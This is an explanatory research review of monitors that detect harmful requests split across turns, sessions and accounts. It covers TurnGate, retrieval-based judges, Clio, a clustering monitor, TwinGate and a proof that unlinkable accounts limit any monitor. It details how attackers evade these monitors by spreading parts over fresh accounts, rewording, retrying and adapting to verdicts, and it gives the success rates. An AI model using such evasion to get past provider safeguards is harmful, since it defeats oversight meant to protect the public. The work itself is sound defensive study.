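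TurnGate also lost accuracy on subjects outside its training. Shen and colleagues score harmful conversations from 0 to 1, giving full marks for blocking at the right turn and partial marks for blocking early. TurnGate scored 0.60 when trained on both chemistry and cybersecurity. It scored 0.40 on cybersecurity after training only on chemistry, and 0.47 on chemistry after training only on cybersecurity. Against an automated attacker that could adapt to its blocks, it still reduced the attack success rate by up to 45% in one category of harm.

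*Conf-Guard* (2026) aims for a statistical guarantee on when a monitor halts a conversation. A provider would choose a probability, say 90%, and the monitor would halt the conversation no later than the right turn at least that often. Such guarantees, called conformal, ordinarily require future conversations to resemble the ones used to calibrate the monitor, and an attacker who changes tactics can break that condition.

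Memory helps a monitor most when the link between two steps can be written as an exact rule. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a monitor that records, for example, when an agent has read sensitive data, and flags a later attempt to send that data elsewhere. In a test with 120 sessions, the monitor caught every critical step with memory and none without it. The perfect score is probably due in part to how closely the rules matched the test cases. Few split requests leave such clear evidence, because the attacker combines the answers outside the provider's system.

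All of these monitors need the earlier turns as input. For TurnGate, xₜ must contain every previous question and answer. If the user starts a new conversation for each part of the request, xₜ contains only one question and one answer, and the monitor becomes a stateless check.

Isak and Dressman measured how much splitting a request affects the protection that models' own safety training provides. They gave nine models the same sets of subtasks in three ways, for 1,080 runs in all. The attack success rate averaged 18.7% when one message contained all the subtasks, 26% when they followed one another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the subtasks were spread out more. Splitting didn't meaningfully raise the success rate for two of the nine models.

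### Fetching the related requests

A provider could restore the missing context by searching a user's old sessions for requests related to the new one. Liao and colleagues tested this with a bank of past requests. An encoder converts the new request into an embedding, which is used to find the K past requests with the most similar embeddings. A language model then reads the new request and the K old ones together, infers what task they might serve and judges whether that task is harmful.

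An ordinary encoder finds requests on the same topic, but the parts of one task may be on different topics. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small encoder with a contrastive loss that treats two parts of the same task as a matching pair. Such an encoder also links requests from innocent users who want both parts, so the second model has to decide whether the combination is harmful.

Retrieval helped considerably. The researchers reworded the test requests so that the encoder couldn't rely on shared phrasing, and used Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. With one retrieved request, the judge identified 49.5% of the parts that belonged to harmful tasks. With five, it identified 76.5%, and its precision fell only slightly, from 92.9% to 91.2%. When the researchers bypassed the encoder and supplied five genuine parts of the same task, the judge still identified only 77.5%, so most of the remaining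 misses were the judge's errors, and better retrieval could add little.

The researchers also hid the parts among 50,000 real chatbot messages. For 95.7% of the parts, the closest match was still another part of the same task. Adding 24 competing tasks lowered this to 91.0%. Adding five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each part lowered it to 77.2%. As with the buffers, a large volume of unrelated traffic hurt matching much less than a few very similar requests did.

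The look-alikes reduced retrieval accuracy especially for harmful tasks, where accuracy matters most. With both kinds of interference present, the five encoders the researchers compared ranked a correct match first for 88% to 96% of the parts of innocent tasks, but for only 51% to 62% of the parts of harmful ones.

Liao and colleagues recommend the method for monitoring and for choosing which cases to examine more closely. They warn that it could combine an innocent user's unrelated requests into a task that looks harmful. It also finds nothing if the other parts aren't in the bank, as happens when an actor spreads them over several accounts and the provider searches only one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues respond by monitoring groups of users together. Sun and colleagues show that a useful defense needs groups that persist and that the provider can recognize.

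## Monitors that group similar requests from all users

An attacker who sends each part of a request from a different account leaves nothing to find in any one user's history. The provider can search everyone's requests instead, but it has to pick out a few related ones from millions. It also has to find them before it answers, because the attacker keeps any answer already given.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic was using by 2024 to summarize conversations from many accounts, group them by meaning and label the groups for staff to examine. In one large group, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Searching for matching text would have missed several schemes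 that the system found. However, the system needs a pattern that runs through many conversations, so its developers don't consider it useful for catching rare misuse. Anthropic also takes no automatic action based on the groups alone.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues turned this kind of grouping into a monitor that decides on each request as it arrives.

### From a single request to a cluster

The monitor handles a new request as follows:

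1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An encoder converts the same text into an embedding.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with the center of every existing cluster, which is roughly the average embedding of its members.
4. If the nearest center is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its center slightly. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster.
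5. The cluster keeps a list of its suspicious entries, without duplicates and in order of their scores.
6. If the request looks suspicious by itself, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a second language model reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries and allows or refuses it. All other requests go through.

The monitor adds each new embedding e to the cluster whose center cⱼ gives the largest dot product e · cⱼ. If that value is below a threshold, the monitor starts a new cluster instead.

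A cluster has enough evidence when its k highest scores add up to more than a set total,

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > θ,

and each of the k scores is above a minimum. Suppose that k is 4, θ is 1.6 and the minimum is 0.3. Four requests with scores of 0.45 add up to 1.8 and trigger a review, although none of them would have raised an alarm alone. A hundred requests with scores of 0.1 trigger nothing, because only the top four count and they are all below the minimum. A popular topic therefore doesn't become suspicious through volume alone. The list resembles the buffer that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues kept for each user, except that it now belongs to a cluster and can hold requests from many accounts.

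Comparing requests with cluster centers keeps the amount of computation manageable. Let d be the length of an embedding, N the number of stored requests and M the number of clusters. Regrouping all the requests each time a new one arrives takes about d × N² multiplications. Comparing the new request with every stored request takes d × N, and comparing it with the centers takes d × M, plus a little sorting. With invented figures of 1,000 numbers per embedding, a million stored requests and 1,000 clusters, the three methods take a million billion, a billion and a million multiplications, respectively. The advantage of using centers lasts only while there are far fewer clusters than requests, so the monitor merges clusters that keep matching the same requests.

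The second model's review is the slow step, and few requests reach it. For about 99% of requests, the researchers measured little delay beyond that of a standard monitor, in which the first model scores requests by itself. The added delay would be larger for a provider that doesn't already have a language model read every request. The reviews may also affect more people than the 1% figure suggests. If an agent sends 200 requests during one task and the second model reviews a random 1% of requests, nearly nine in ten such tasks will include at least one review.

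The second model receives a summary of the cluster and a list of entries, each with its score, session and text extract. Under its instructions, it should first check whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and give more weight to a pattern that recurs across sessions. It should refuse the request if the sessions together reveal a coherent attack, and allow it if the evidence is isolated, defensive or educational. According to the instructions, this policy can block legitimate security work.

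Several sessions may come from different people, though, and the list doesn't show whether they do. Two students working on the same security exercise would look much like one attacker with two accounts, and a whole class might look more suspicious still. The system then refuses the next request that falls in that cluster, whoever sent it.

### Matching text by meaning

Blacklight could match pictures by their pieces because an attacker's pictures were nearly identical. A user can ask for the same thing in completely different words, so a monitor for text has to compare meanings. Embeddings make this possible, but they capture meaning only roughly.

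Ordinary rewording reduces encoders' accuracy only modestly. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) had a language model rephrase the texts in nine standard tests of how well the similarity of two embeddings matches people's judgments of the two texts. The rephrasing changed most of the words but kept nearly the same meaning. The average score of five encoders fell by 3.9 points on a scale with a maximum of 100. Larger encoders did not necessarily lose less. In one family of three, the largest lost 5.0 points and the smallest lost 4.2. The paraphrases were not written to mislead an encoder.

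A more basic difficulty is that an embedding captures a text's topic better than its exact meaning. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, tested encoders on pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words and may or may not mean the same thing. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" would be a pair with different meanings. Most of the encoders distinguished pairs that matched in meaning from pairs that didn't with an AUC between 0.55 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. When a language model processed both sentences together, a simple classifier using the model's internal state reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96.

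Deng's pairs are deliberately hard. On a collection of more natural question pairs, a classifier that had only the separate representations reached 0.72 to 0.77, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for joint reading. Some models that read both texts together also did badly on the hard pairs, because their developers had trained them to judge relevance to a search. Still, the results support a two-step design like that of the monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, in which embeddings find requests on related subjects with little computation and a language model then reads them side by side. Joint reading should matter even more for split requests, because their parts differ in meaning and share only a purpose.

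Innocent users' text requests also resemble each other much more often than their pictures did. In *TweakLLM*, Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) adapted stored answers to new questions to save computing. They stored half of each of two large collections of chatbot conversations and searched it for the closest match to each query in the other half. In one collection, 68% of the queries had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (identical embeddings score 1). In the other, WildChat, 40% did. A text monitor that refused anything this close to an earlier request, as Blacklight does with pictures, would refuse about half of ordinary traffic.

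Close matches can also differ in intent. For example, Cheema and colleagues note that an encoder may treat asking why something is good and asking why it is bad as nearly the same question. In a human-labeled collection of similar questions, about 10% of the matches at a similarity threshold of 0.7 were wrong, even though a second model had helped choose them. Raising the threshold to 0.97 reduced the errors to 3%, but the system then found only about a fifth of the true matches.

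### Attacks hidden in simulated traffic

To test their monitor, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an automated attacker that attempts public hacking exercises. A weaker model is given the whole task and sends parts of it to a stronger model with safeguards, which receives each part in a fresh context. The weaker model solved none of ten hard exercises by itself, but solved 37% to 40% with this help. As in the earlier study of biology questions, the benefit depends on the attacker's model. Another model, GLM-5, solved 90% of the exercises without help.

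The researchers then mixed 50 attacks into innocent conversations from coding and web-browsing agents. Both the clustering monitor and the standard one used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, for every judgment. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and the false-positive rate was the share of innocent conversations with a refusal:

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate (innocent conversations) |
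|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Memory helped in each of these comparisons. The gap at 1.47% is five or six of the 50 attacks. The researchers ran the test five times with different innocent traffic, but a different set of attacks could change the gap noticeably.

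At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the clustering monitor would refuse something in 14,700 of every million innocent conversations. The standard monitor would refuse just as many at this setting. Memory therefore improves recall, but both monitors still raise too many false alarms. Attacks were also far more common in the simulation than they are likely to be in real traffic. If a million conversations contained ten attacks, the clustering monitor would catch six or seven at this recall and interrupt about 2,200 innocent conversations for each attack caught.

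More traffic makes attacks harder to detect for a monitor with memory, because its clusters fill up with other people's requests. A stateless check evaluates each conversation separately, so its results don't depend on traffic. With ten innocent conversations per harmful one, the clustering monitor caught up to 87.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate no higher than 3.09%. With a hundred, catching 85.0% required a false-positive rate of 4.30%.

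The standard monitor did surprisingly well here, given that the researchers call such monitors blind to distributed attacks and that it caught only about 20% of them in an earlier test. This may be because the simulation counts an attack as caught if even one part is suspicious. If so, many of these attacks contained at least one part that looked wrong by itself, which a well-split request wouldn't. The innocent traffic was also easier than it could have been, because it consisted of general programming and web tasks without matched controls.

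Catching an attack early matters as much as catching it at all, because the attacker keeps whatever an agent has already done. With a hundred innocent conversations per harmful one, the clustering monitor reduced the measured detection time from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. This measure treats missed attacks as if they were caught at their last step, so part of the gain comes from missing fewer attacks. The clustering monitor caught 85.0% at this setting, compared with 68.3% for the standard one. The researchers report that detection came before the most harmful stages of an attack, but an attacker can still get a good deal of help in 25 steps.

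### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They knew its design, could see the scores and cluster assignments, and could open new sessions or clear the monitor's memory at any time. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They targeted exercises that the guarded model could solve but their own models generally couldn't.

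The monitor flagged all 29 sessions in which an attacker split a task within one conversation. It also flagged 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which attackers tried to mislead the second model through the text it reads. For attacks spread over several sessions, the flagging rate rose as related activity accumulated elsewhere.

The exercise exposed two weaknesses: reworded attacks were scattered over neighboring clusters, and old, ambiguous entries caused false alarms. The final version lets a request belong to several clusters, removes duplicates, and shows the second model only the most suspicious entries. Even with these changes, the researchers expect that an attacker who works hard enough can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

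The monitor's success against repeated attempts at ordinary jailbreaks surprised the researchers. Each variant of a reused prompt may pass the first model, but the variants end up in the same cluster, where the second model can compare them. The flagging rate kept rising as the amount of related text in other sessions grew. Within a single conversation, it rose over the first few thousand tokens and then leveled off, so the other sessions provided evidence that a longer conversation didn't.

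*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* studied repeated jailbreak attempts, not split tasks. Clustering cut the success rates of two standard jailbreaking methods from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but attackers who adapted to the defence reached success rates of up to 100%.

### TwinGate

An ordinary encoder puts the parts of a split request in the same cluster only if they are about similar things. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to place the parts of one harmful task close together even when their subjects differ. They assume that the provider has no reliable account or network data, so their monitor, also called TwinGate, uses only the text and arrival order of the requests.

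The training objective is another contrastive loss. Let zᵢ be the embedding of one part of a harmful task, and let P be the set of other texts in the training batch that belong to the same task. The loss for that part is

Lᵢ = −(1 / |P|) × Σ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) ],

where the outer sum runs over the texts p in P, the inner one runs over all other texts j in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly small differences count. The loss is small when the part lies much nearer to the rest of its own task than to anything else. If P contains a single text, the fraction can then approach 1 and the loss zero. If P contains more, their fractions add up to at most 1, so the loss can't fall below log |P|.

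Suppose a batch contains one matching part and two innocent requests, and τ is 0.1. Before training, the similarity might be 0.2 for the matching part and 0.3 and 0.1 for the innocent requests. The fraction is about 0.24 and the loss is 1.4. If training changes the similarities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the fraction rises above 0.99 and the loss falls almost to zero.

The loss is asymmetric because it is calculated only for parts of harmful tasks. Innocent requests appear in the denominator, so training pushes harmful parts away from them but never pulls two innocent requests together. Liao and colleagues instead treated the parts of any task as a match. When Sun, Li and colleagues also pulled the parts of innocent tasks together, performance collapsed.

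Two parts of a task may have so little in common that an encoder can't easily learn to connect them directly, so the researchers included the complete harmful request in the training data. Each part is related to the complete request, so training moves the parts toward it and therefore toward each other. The results were much worse when the researchers left the complete requests out of training. The test data never included them, since an attacker wouldn't send one.

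TwinGate uses its trained encoder alongside an ordinary one, and makes up to two checks:

1. If the ordinary encoder finds an earlier request that is almost the same as the new one, TwinGate repeats the verdict it gave then.
2. Otherwise, the trained encoder looks for the earlier request that is most likely to belong to the same harmful task. If the similarity is above a threshold, TwinGate refuses the new request.

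The first check keeps common innocent questions from forming clusters that look like attacks. It also repeats mistakes, so one wrong refusal could affect everyone who later asks the same question. The main test couldn't measure this because the researchers had removed duplicates from their data.

### Training data and results

The dataset's 3.62 million requests include 603,842 independent innocent requests, 250,625 innocent tasks with their parts, and 8,681 harmful tasks with theirs. The same three language models split the innocent and the harmful tasks, so that an encoder couldn't separate them just by recognizing a model's style. The researchers kept a harmful split only if the combined answers received the highest rating for harmfulness. They trained on 80% of the data, set the thresholds on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%, keeping all parts of a task in the same portion.

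On the test data, TwinGate refused at least one part of over 76% of the harmful tasks. It refused fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests caught a similar share of the harmful tasks but flagged more than 10% of innocent requests.

The clustering monitor achieved 65.8% recall at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. TwinGate's advantage over it may be smaller than it looks, because TwinGate's false-positive rate is per request and the clustering monitor's is per conversation. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.2% per request would give a conversation of seven or eight requests about a 1.5% chance of a refusal. The two monitors also faced different attacks, so their recall isn't directly comparable.

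TwinGate can't catch the first part of an attack because nothing related is in its memory yet. On average, its first refusal came at position 2.65 in the sequence, after the attacker had received one or two answers. When the researchers made it wait for three earlier matching requests before refusing, recall fell from 77% to 51%, and the first refusal came at position 4.11 on average.

TwinGate is fast because it doesn't need a language model to read the requests and generate text about them. On a server with four graphics processors, it handled over 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for safety filters based on larger models. At least 99% of its checks finished in under 0.3 seconds, even under heavy load. A provider can run the checks while the main model is still processing the request, so users may not notice any delay.

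Memory is a tighter limit. One processor with 40 gigabytes could hold 6 million requests, or about an hour of traffic at full speed. When the store is full, TwinGate merges similar requests into one entry and keeps the entries with the most recent matches. In tests with attacks whose parts were as far apart in the stream as possible, results held up well when the store had room for a quarter of all requests, but became much worse at a tenth. At the one-quarter ratio, 6 million entries would cover about four hours of traffic at full speed, and covering 30 days would take roughly 180 times as much memory.

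TwinGate also did well against rewording in the researchers' own tests. An automated attacker that succeeded 99% of the time without a defense succeeded 9% of the time against TwinGate. That is lower than the recall in the main test would suggest, and the researchers attribute the difference to the attacker's failed attempts, which stay in the store and make later parts of the same task easier to recognize. Rewording every part raised the success rate to 16%, and an attacker with the trained encoder's exact weights reached 18%. Extra attempts helped the attacker little. When the researchers left all the attacks by one of the three splitting models out of the training data, TwinGate caught that model's attacks nearly as well as before.

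Low false-positive rates on this dataset may not carry over to matched controls. The harmful tasks came from collections of dangerous requests and the innocent ones from general collections of instructions, so the encoder may have learned partly to recognize sensitive subjects. TwinGate also cannot distinguish three strangers who ask for A, B and C from one attacker who asks for all three, so it would refuse the second or third stranger just as readily. In a later study with the same first author, Sun, Zhao and colleagues replayed attacks among matched controls. Adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor stopped none of the attacks within the study's limits on false positives.

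## A proof of what monitoring cannot do when accounts cannot be linked

TwinGate and the clustering monitor both refuse a request because related requests came before it, whoever sent them. This works well only if something in the provider's records tends to distinguish one actor with three accounts from three unconnected people. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove how well the best possible monitor can do when the records contain nothing that helps make this distinction.

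Suppose the requests for A, B and C in the earlier example come from three accounts. In one case, the accounts belong to one actor, who combines the answers outside the service. In the other, they belong to three strangers. The provider's log records every request, account, time and network route, and it is identical in both cases.

The proof compares the two worlds one request at a time. A monitor may make random choices, so the proof gives it the same random numbers in both worlds. The first request is the same in both, so the monitor returns the same verdict. When the second request arrives, the log (including the first verdict) is still the same, so the second verdict is too, and so is the third. If the monitor allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the first world and nothing happens in the second. A monitor that blocks everything prevents the attack but still can't distinguish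 the two worlds.

Further analysis of the log doesn't change this. Embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries, draft answers and the model's internal activations all come from the requests, so they are the same in both worlds. A monitor that keeps retraining on the log is also the same in both. This follows from the data processing inequality, the rule that processing data can't add information about something the data doesn't reflect.

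The argument shows that a provider can't tell for certain from a log who combined the answers, but a monitor only has to be right most of the time. If 99 of every 100 logs like this one came from attackers, a provider could block them all and seldom be wrong. The stronger result therefore needs an assumption about how likely such a log is to come from an attacker.

### The price of blocking an attack

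Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal monitor that has the whole log, unlimited computing power and perfect information about which part of which forbidden task each request would supply. It also has every link between accounts that the service can establish. The only information it lacks is who combines the answers. A real monitor that works from the same log can't do better, because the ideal one could always run the same procedure without using its extra information.

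The result depends on matched controls, the innocent requests for the same capabilities that the attacker needs. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve is

max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the average number of matched controls that the monitor blocks. D is the sum, over all tasks, of the number of matched controls for the part of the task that has the fewest.

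For example, suppose one task needs A, B and C, which 40, 10 and 25 innocent users also request, respectively. Another needs X and Y, which 30 and 60 innocent users request. The smallest number for the first task is 10 and for the second is 30, so D is 10 + 30 = 40. A provider willing to block ten innocent requests can lower the attack success rate only to 1 − 10/40 = 75%.

Eleven requests for part B arrive, one of them from the attacker, and the monitor cannot distinguish it from the others. If it blocks the attacker's request with probability p, it must block each of the others with the same probability, which makes 10p innocent requests on average. Stopping the task at A or C would block more. Stopping the first task with probability r therefore means blocking at least 10r innocent requests on average, and stopping the second with the same probability means blocking at least 30r. The total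 is at least 40r, so if the monitor may block no more than ten innocent requests on average, r can be at most 1/4.

A simple policy achieves this limit. Before the requests arrive, the provider tosses a weighted coin. With probability 1/4 it blocks every request for B and every request for X, and otherwise it blocks nothing. The same coin must cover both tasks, because with a separate coin for each, an attacker satisfied with either task would succeed about 94% of the time instead of 75%.

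When nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from matched controls, the best any monitor can do is sometimes refuse a capability to everyone. A stateless check can do the same, because this policy uses no memory.

The formula holds under four assumptions:

1. The attacker gets only one attempt at each part.
2. The listed parts are the only way to complete a task.
3. No request supplies a part of more than one task.
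4. Given everything in the log, the attacker's request for a part is equally likely to be any of the requests for that part.

To reach the limit, the provider also has to know which part of each task has the fewest matched controls. The result depends most on the fourth assumption, which the researchers call role exchangeability. That assumption fails if attackers tend to use newer accounts than innocent users do, ask at odd hours, or word their requests differently.

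Khilar, who derived a similar limit for groups of accounts that copy a model, also calculated what a small difference of this kind is worth. If D(P₁‖P₀) measures how much a week's traffic with a campaign differs statistically from one without, the best test with a false-alarm rate of α needs about

ln(1/α) / D(P₁‖P₀)

weeks to notice the campaign. With α at 1% and a difference of 0.5, that is about nine weeks. A faint difference can therefore expose a campaign that runs for months, but someone who needs three answers may be finished on the first day.

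### What the formula gives on real numbers

Sun and colleagues built a collection of 91 forbidden programming tasks with 365 parts and 11,393 matched controls. Each part has 10 to 53 controls. D = 1,998 is the sum, over all tasks, of the smallest number of controls for any of the task's parts.

Stopping every attack therefore means blocking 1,998 of the 11,393 matched controls, or 17.54%. If the provider can block at most 1% of the controls, or about 114, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%.

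That figure describes the task with the least protection. A provider could instead use all 114 blocked requests on the tasks that need the fewest blocks to protect. Each task needs at least ten, so the provider could protect at most 11 of the 91 tasks, and average success would stay above 87%. Protecting a quarter of the tasks this way would require blocking 2.23% of the controls.

The figure of 17.54% also depends on how the collection was built. It is the share of matched controls that belong to the least requested part of each task. It would be 25% (91 out of 365) if every part had the same number of controls, and close to zero if each task had one part that almost nobody else asked for. But the researchers kept only tasks in which every part had at least ten controls, which excluded 171 of the 262 that otherwise qualified. The number of controls depends on how many variants a language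 model wrote and how many passed the tests, so it doesn't show how often people really ask for these things.

Protection requires somewhat fewer controls if one request can supply parts of several tasks, which the third assumption rules out. When 80% of the parts were shared between tasks, full protection took 13.41% of the controls.

Refusals of innocent requests look far rarer as a share of all traffic. In one of the study's simulations, matched controls made up 0.061% of innocent requests, so a monitor that blocked a quarter of them would refuse only about 0.016% of all innocent requests, or one in 6,400. But the people refused are mostly those whose work involves these capabilities. A provider might reasonably accept this to prevent help with biological weapons, but would find it much harder to justify for ordinary programming.

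### When innocent users have familiar accounts

A monitor can do much better when innocent users return through accounts it recognizes. Suppose all the matched controls for a part come from one long-standing account, perhaps a company's, while the attacker uses new accounts. The monitor can then choose one part of each task and block the first request for it from any unfamiliar account. This wrongly blocks the company's first request for that part but not its later ones. Across 91 tasks, the monitor wrongly blocks 91 of 11,393 requests, or 0.80%, and every one-attempt attack fails.

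Real traffic presumably lies between this case and the one in which every innocent request comes from a new account. Sun and colleagues simulated 800 random ways of dividing the matched controls among accounts. With 1% of them blocked, the median attack success rate was 80%, and the rate was between 36% and 91% in nine out of ten simulations. The outcome depends heavily on how often innocent people use new accounts to ask for sensitive capabilities. A provider could measure this from its own logs, but the study had no such data.

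Blocking unfamiliar accounts also puts the whole burden on newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) found that such a burden is hard to avoid when new names are free. In its model, randomly paired players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators gain 1 point each, a player who cheats a cooperator gains 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two cheats gain nothing. Everyone can look up what each name did before. Permanent names let players trust newcomers and punish only known cheats, but when names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer.

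Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers must accept bad treatment for a while. A model provider that refuses new customers until their accounts are older treats them in a similar way.

Retries weaken the favorable case considerably. An innocent user whom the monitor blocks will also try again, so each person it keeps out uses up more of the budget. Let β be the share of matched controls that the provider is willing to block, d the share it would have to block for full protection against a single attempt, and R the number of attempts allowed for each part. The lowest attack success rate becomes

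max(0, 1 − β / [d × (R − (R − 1)β)]).

With β at 1%, the formula gives:

| Attempts per part | Attack success, innocent users all have new accounts | Attack success, innocent users have familiar accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 99% | 68% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 92% |

Part of this rise occurs because the formula counts every refusal, so an innocent user whom the monitor refuses sixteen times counts sixteen times. If the provider instead counts each innocent task once, and only when the monitor has refused every attempt at it, the limit becomes max(0, 1 − f/d), where f is the share of innocent tasks counted as refused. The number of attempts no longer appears in the formula, so by this measure the favorable case would still hold after any number of retries, provided that the monitor never allowed a retry of a task it had refused.

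Real monitors do give in, because they judge text imperfectly and a second attempt may get a different verdict. If r is the chance that the monitor allows the best available attempt, an attacker with R independent attempts obtains that part with probability

1 − (1 − r)^R.

For r = 10%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 65% with ten attempts and 99.5% with fifty. In one set of tests, two of the monitors kept attack success to 9% and 0% against a single attempt, but one retry raised both figures to about 99%.

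Attackers can also learn from the verdicts. In simulations, attackers who adapted to being allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who did not. The provider learns much less from the verdicts because it can't tell whether a block stopped an attacker or an innocent user.

### Ten policies and 91 tasks

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues first needed tasks that an attacker could complete only by splitting them. They started with 500 synthetic programming tasks, each with an unauthorized purpose, and ran everything in an isolated environment. They used nine tasks to develop the procedure, and two commercial models refused all of the remaining 491 when asked directly. They kept a task only if a weaker model, working for the attacker, couldn't complete it alone but could after sending the parts separately to a guarded model. Automatic tests checked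 each part and the final program. That left 262 tasks, so splitting failed for nearly half of the 491 even with no monitor. The attack success rates below apply only to tasks where splitting had already worked.

For the matched controls, language models rewrote each request to fit an innocent setting, varying the language, organization and style. The researchers kept a rewritten request only if its answer passed the same tests as the original. They also used 1.5 million ordinary requests from public collections.

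The monitors then processed a stream of these requests. The researchers repeatedly changed which request for each part counted as the attacker's, without changing the text, order or accounts, so a monitor could not succeed just by recognizing how the attack requests were written.

A policy was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of ordinary requests. The researchers set the thresholds on separate tasks, then ran a main test on 21 tasks and a further test on 23 tasks from families that no monitor had encountered. Nine of the ten policies could in principle run on a real service, including the one that does nothing. The tenth had an exact list of the part that each request supplied. All ten stayed within the limit for ordinary requests:

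| Policy | Main test: attack success | Main test: matched controls blocked | New families: attack success | New families: matched controls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in one request | 94.6% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety classifier for one request | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.32% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
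| Running summary of past requests | 97.64% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Past requests and a list of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Record of capabilities | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Comparison with known parts | 93.9% | 1.42% | 83.5% | 4.56% |
| Exact list of parts, all accounts pooled | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

The best acceptable policy on the main test kept a running summary of past requests and still let 97.64% of attacks succeed. On the new families, every acceptable policy let at least 99% succeed. The policy with the running summary was not acceptable on these families because it stopped nearly all attacks only by blocking almost two thirds of the matched controls.

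Poor thresholds explain some of this, but not most of it. Even when the researchers chose thresholds already knowing the results on the new families, the lowest attack success rate was 96% when 1% of matched controls were blocked and 60% when 10% were blocked. Reducing the rate to zero still required blocking 65% of matched controls.

Even a perfect monitor could have done only slightly better on the main test. If a monitor blocks 0.64% of that test's matched controls, the formula gives a minimum attack success rate of about 96%. The comparison is rough because the formula applies to the least protected task, while the test reports an average over families.

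The exact list of parts makes the underlying difficulty clearest, since a policy that has it never misreads a request. On the main test, the researchers ran it in two ways and added an imaginary monitor that knows who combines the answers:

| What the monitor tracks | Attack success | Matched controls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Parts obtained by each account | 100% | 0% |
| Parts obtained by all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |
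| Parts obtained by each actor | 0% | 0% |

A provider that tracks each account separately will miss an attacker who uses a new account for every part. Tracking all accounts together treats all users as one attacker, so the provider blocks whoever asks for the last missing part. It also blocks more people than necessary, because it can't know which requests will come later. With hindsight, it could have stopped the same attacks by blocking 17% of the matched controls.

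Sun and colleagues also report that no acceptable monitor was reliably more likely to block the attacker's requests than to block the matched controls. That result was almost guaranteed, because they assigned each request for a given part to the attacker equally often. It confirms that the test follows the proof's fourth assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption holds on a real service.

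### Why the same designs had done well before

These results seem to contradict the earlier tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues and by Sun, Li and colleagues. The original monitors caught most attacks in those tests, but the adapted versions of both stopped none.

The innocent traffic accounts for much of the gap. Neither earlier test included matched controls, so a monitor could do well by recognizing which capabilities an attack needs. In the later study, five of the eight scoring methods could also do this, distinguishing requests for the parts from ordinary requests with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99, but they failed once many innocent users wanted the same parts.

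The adapted monitors also received much less text. The original clustering monitor receives an agent's whole context and uses GPT-4.1 mini for its judgments. The adapted version used a much smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. Every matched control began with a background passage, usually more than 1,800 characters long, and the first 162 characters were the same in all of them. For 2,488 of the 2,491 controls in the main test, the small model received none of the actual request.

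TwinGate's adaptation had a similar fault, as its encoder received only about 4% of a typical request. Sun and colleagues found both problems themselves. Even after they repaired TwinGate's input, it blocked nothing at an acceptable threshold because nearly all the similarity scores were above 0.999. They rescored the other monitors with the shared passage removed, and none could usefully distinguish the original attack requests from the controls. But the published attack success rates appear to come from the original inputs.

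The thresholds differed as well. During calibration, no setting of the adapted clustering monitor was worth using within the two limits, so the researchers switched it off by setting its threshold above the highest possible score. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had let their monitor refuse something in 1.47% to 4.30% of innocent conversations.

The replay is therefore weak evidence about how good the original monitors are. The proof and the policy with the exact list of parts are stronger, because neither depends on how well a small model reads truncated text, but neither refutes the earlier results, which came from easier traffic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that their monitor helps when the parts leave enough repeated, related evidence, but doesn't solve the problem.

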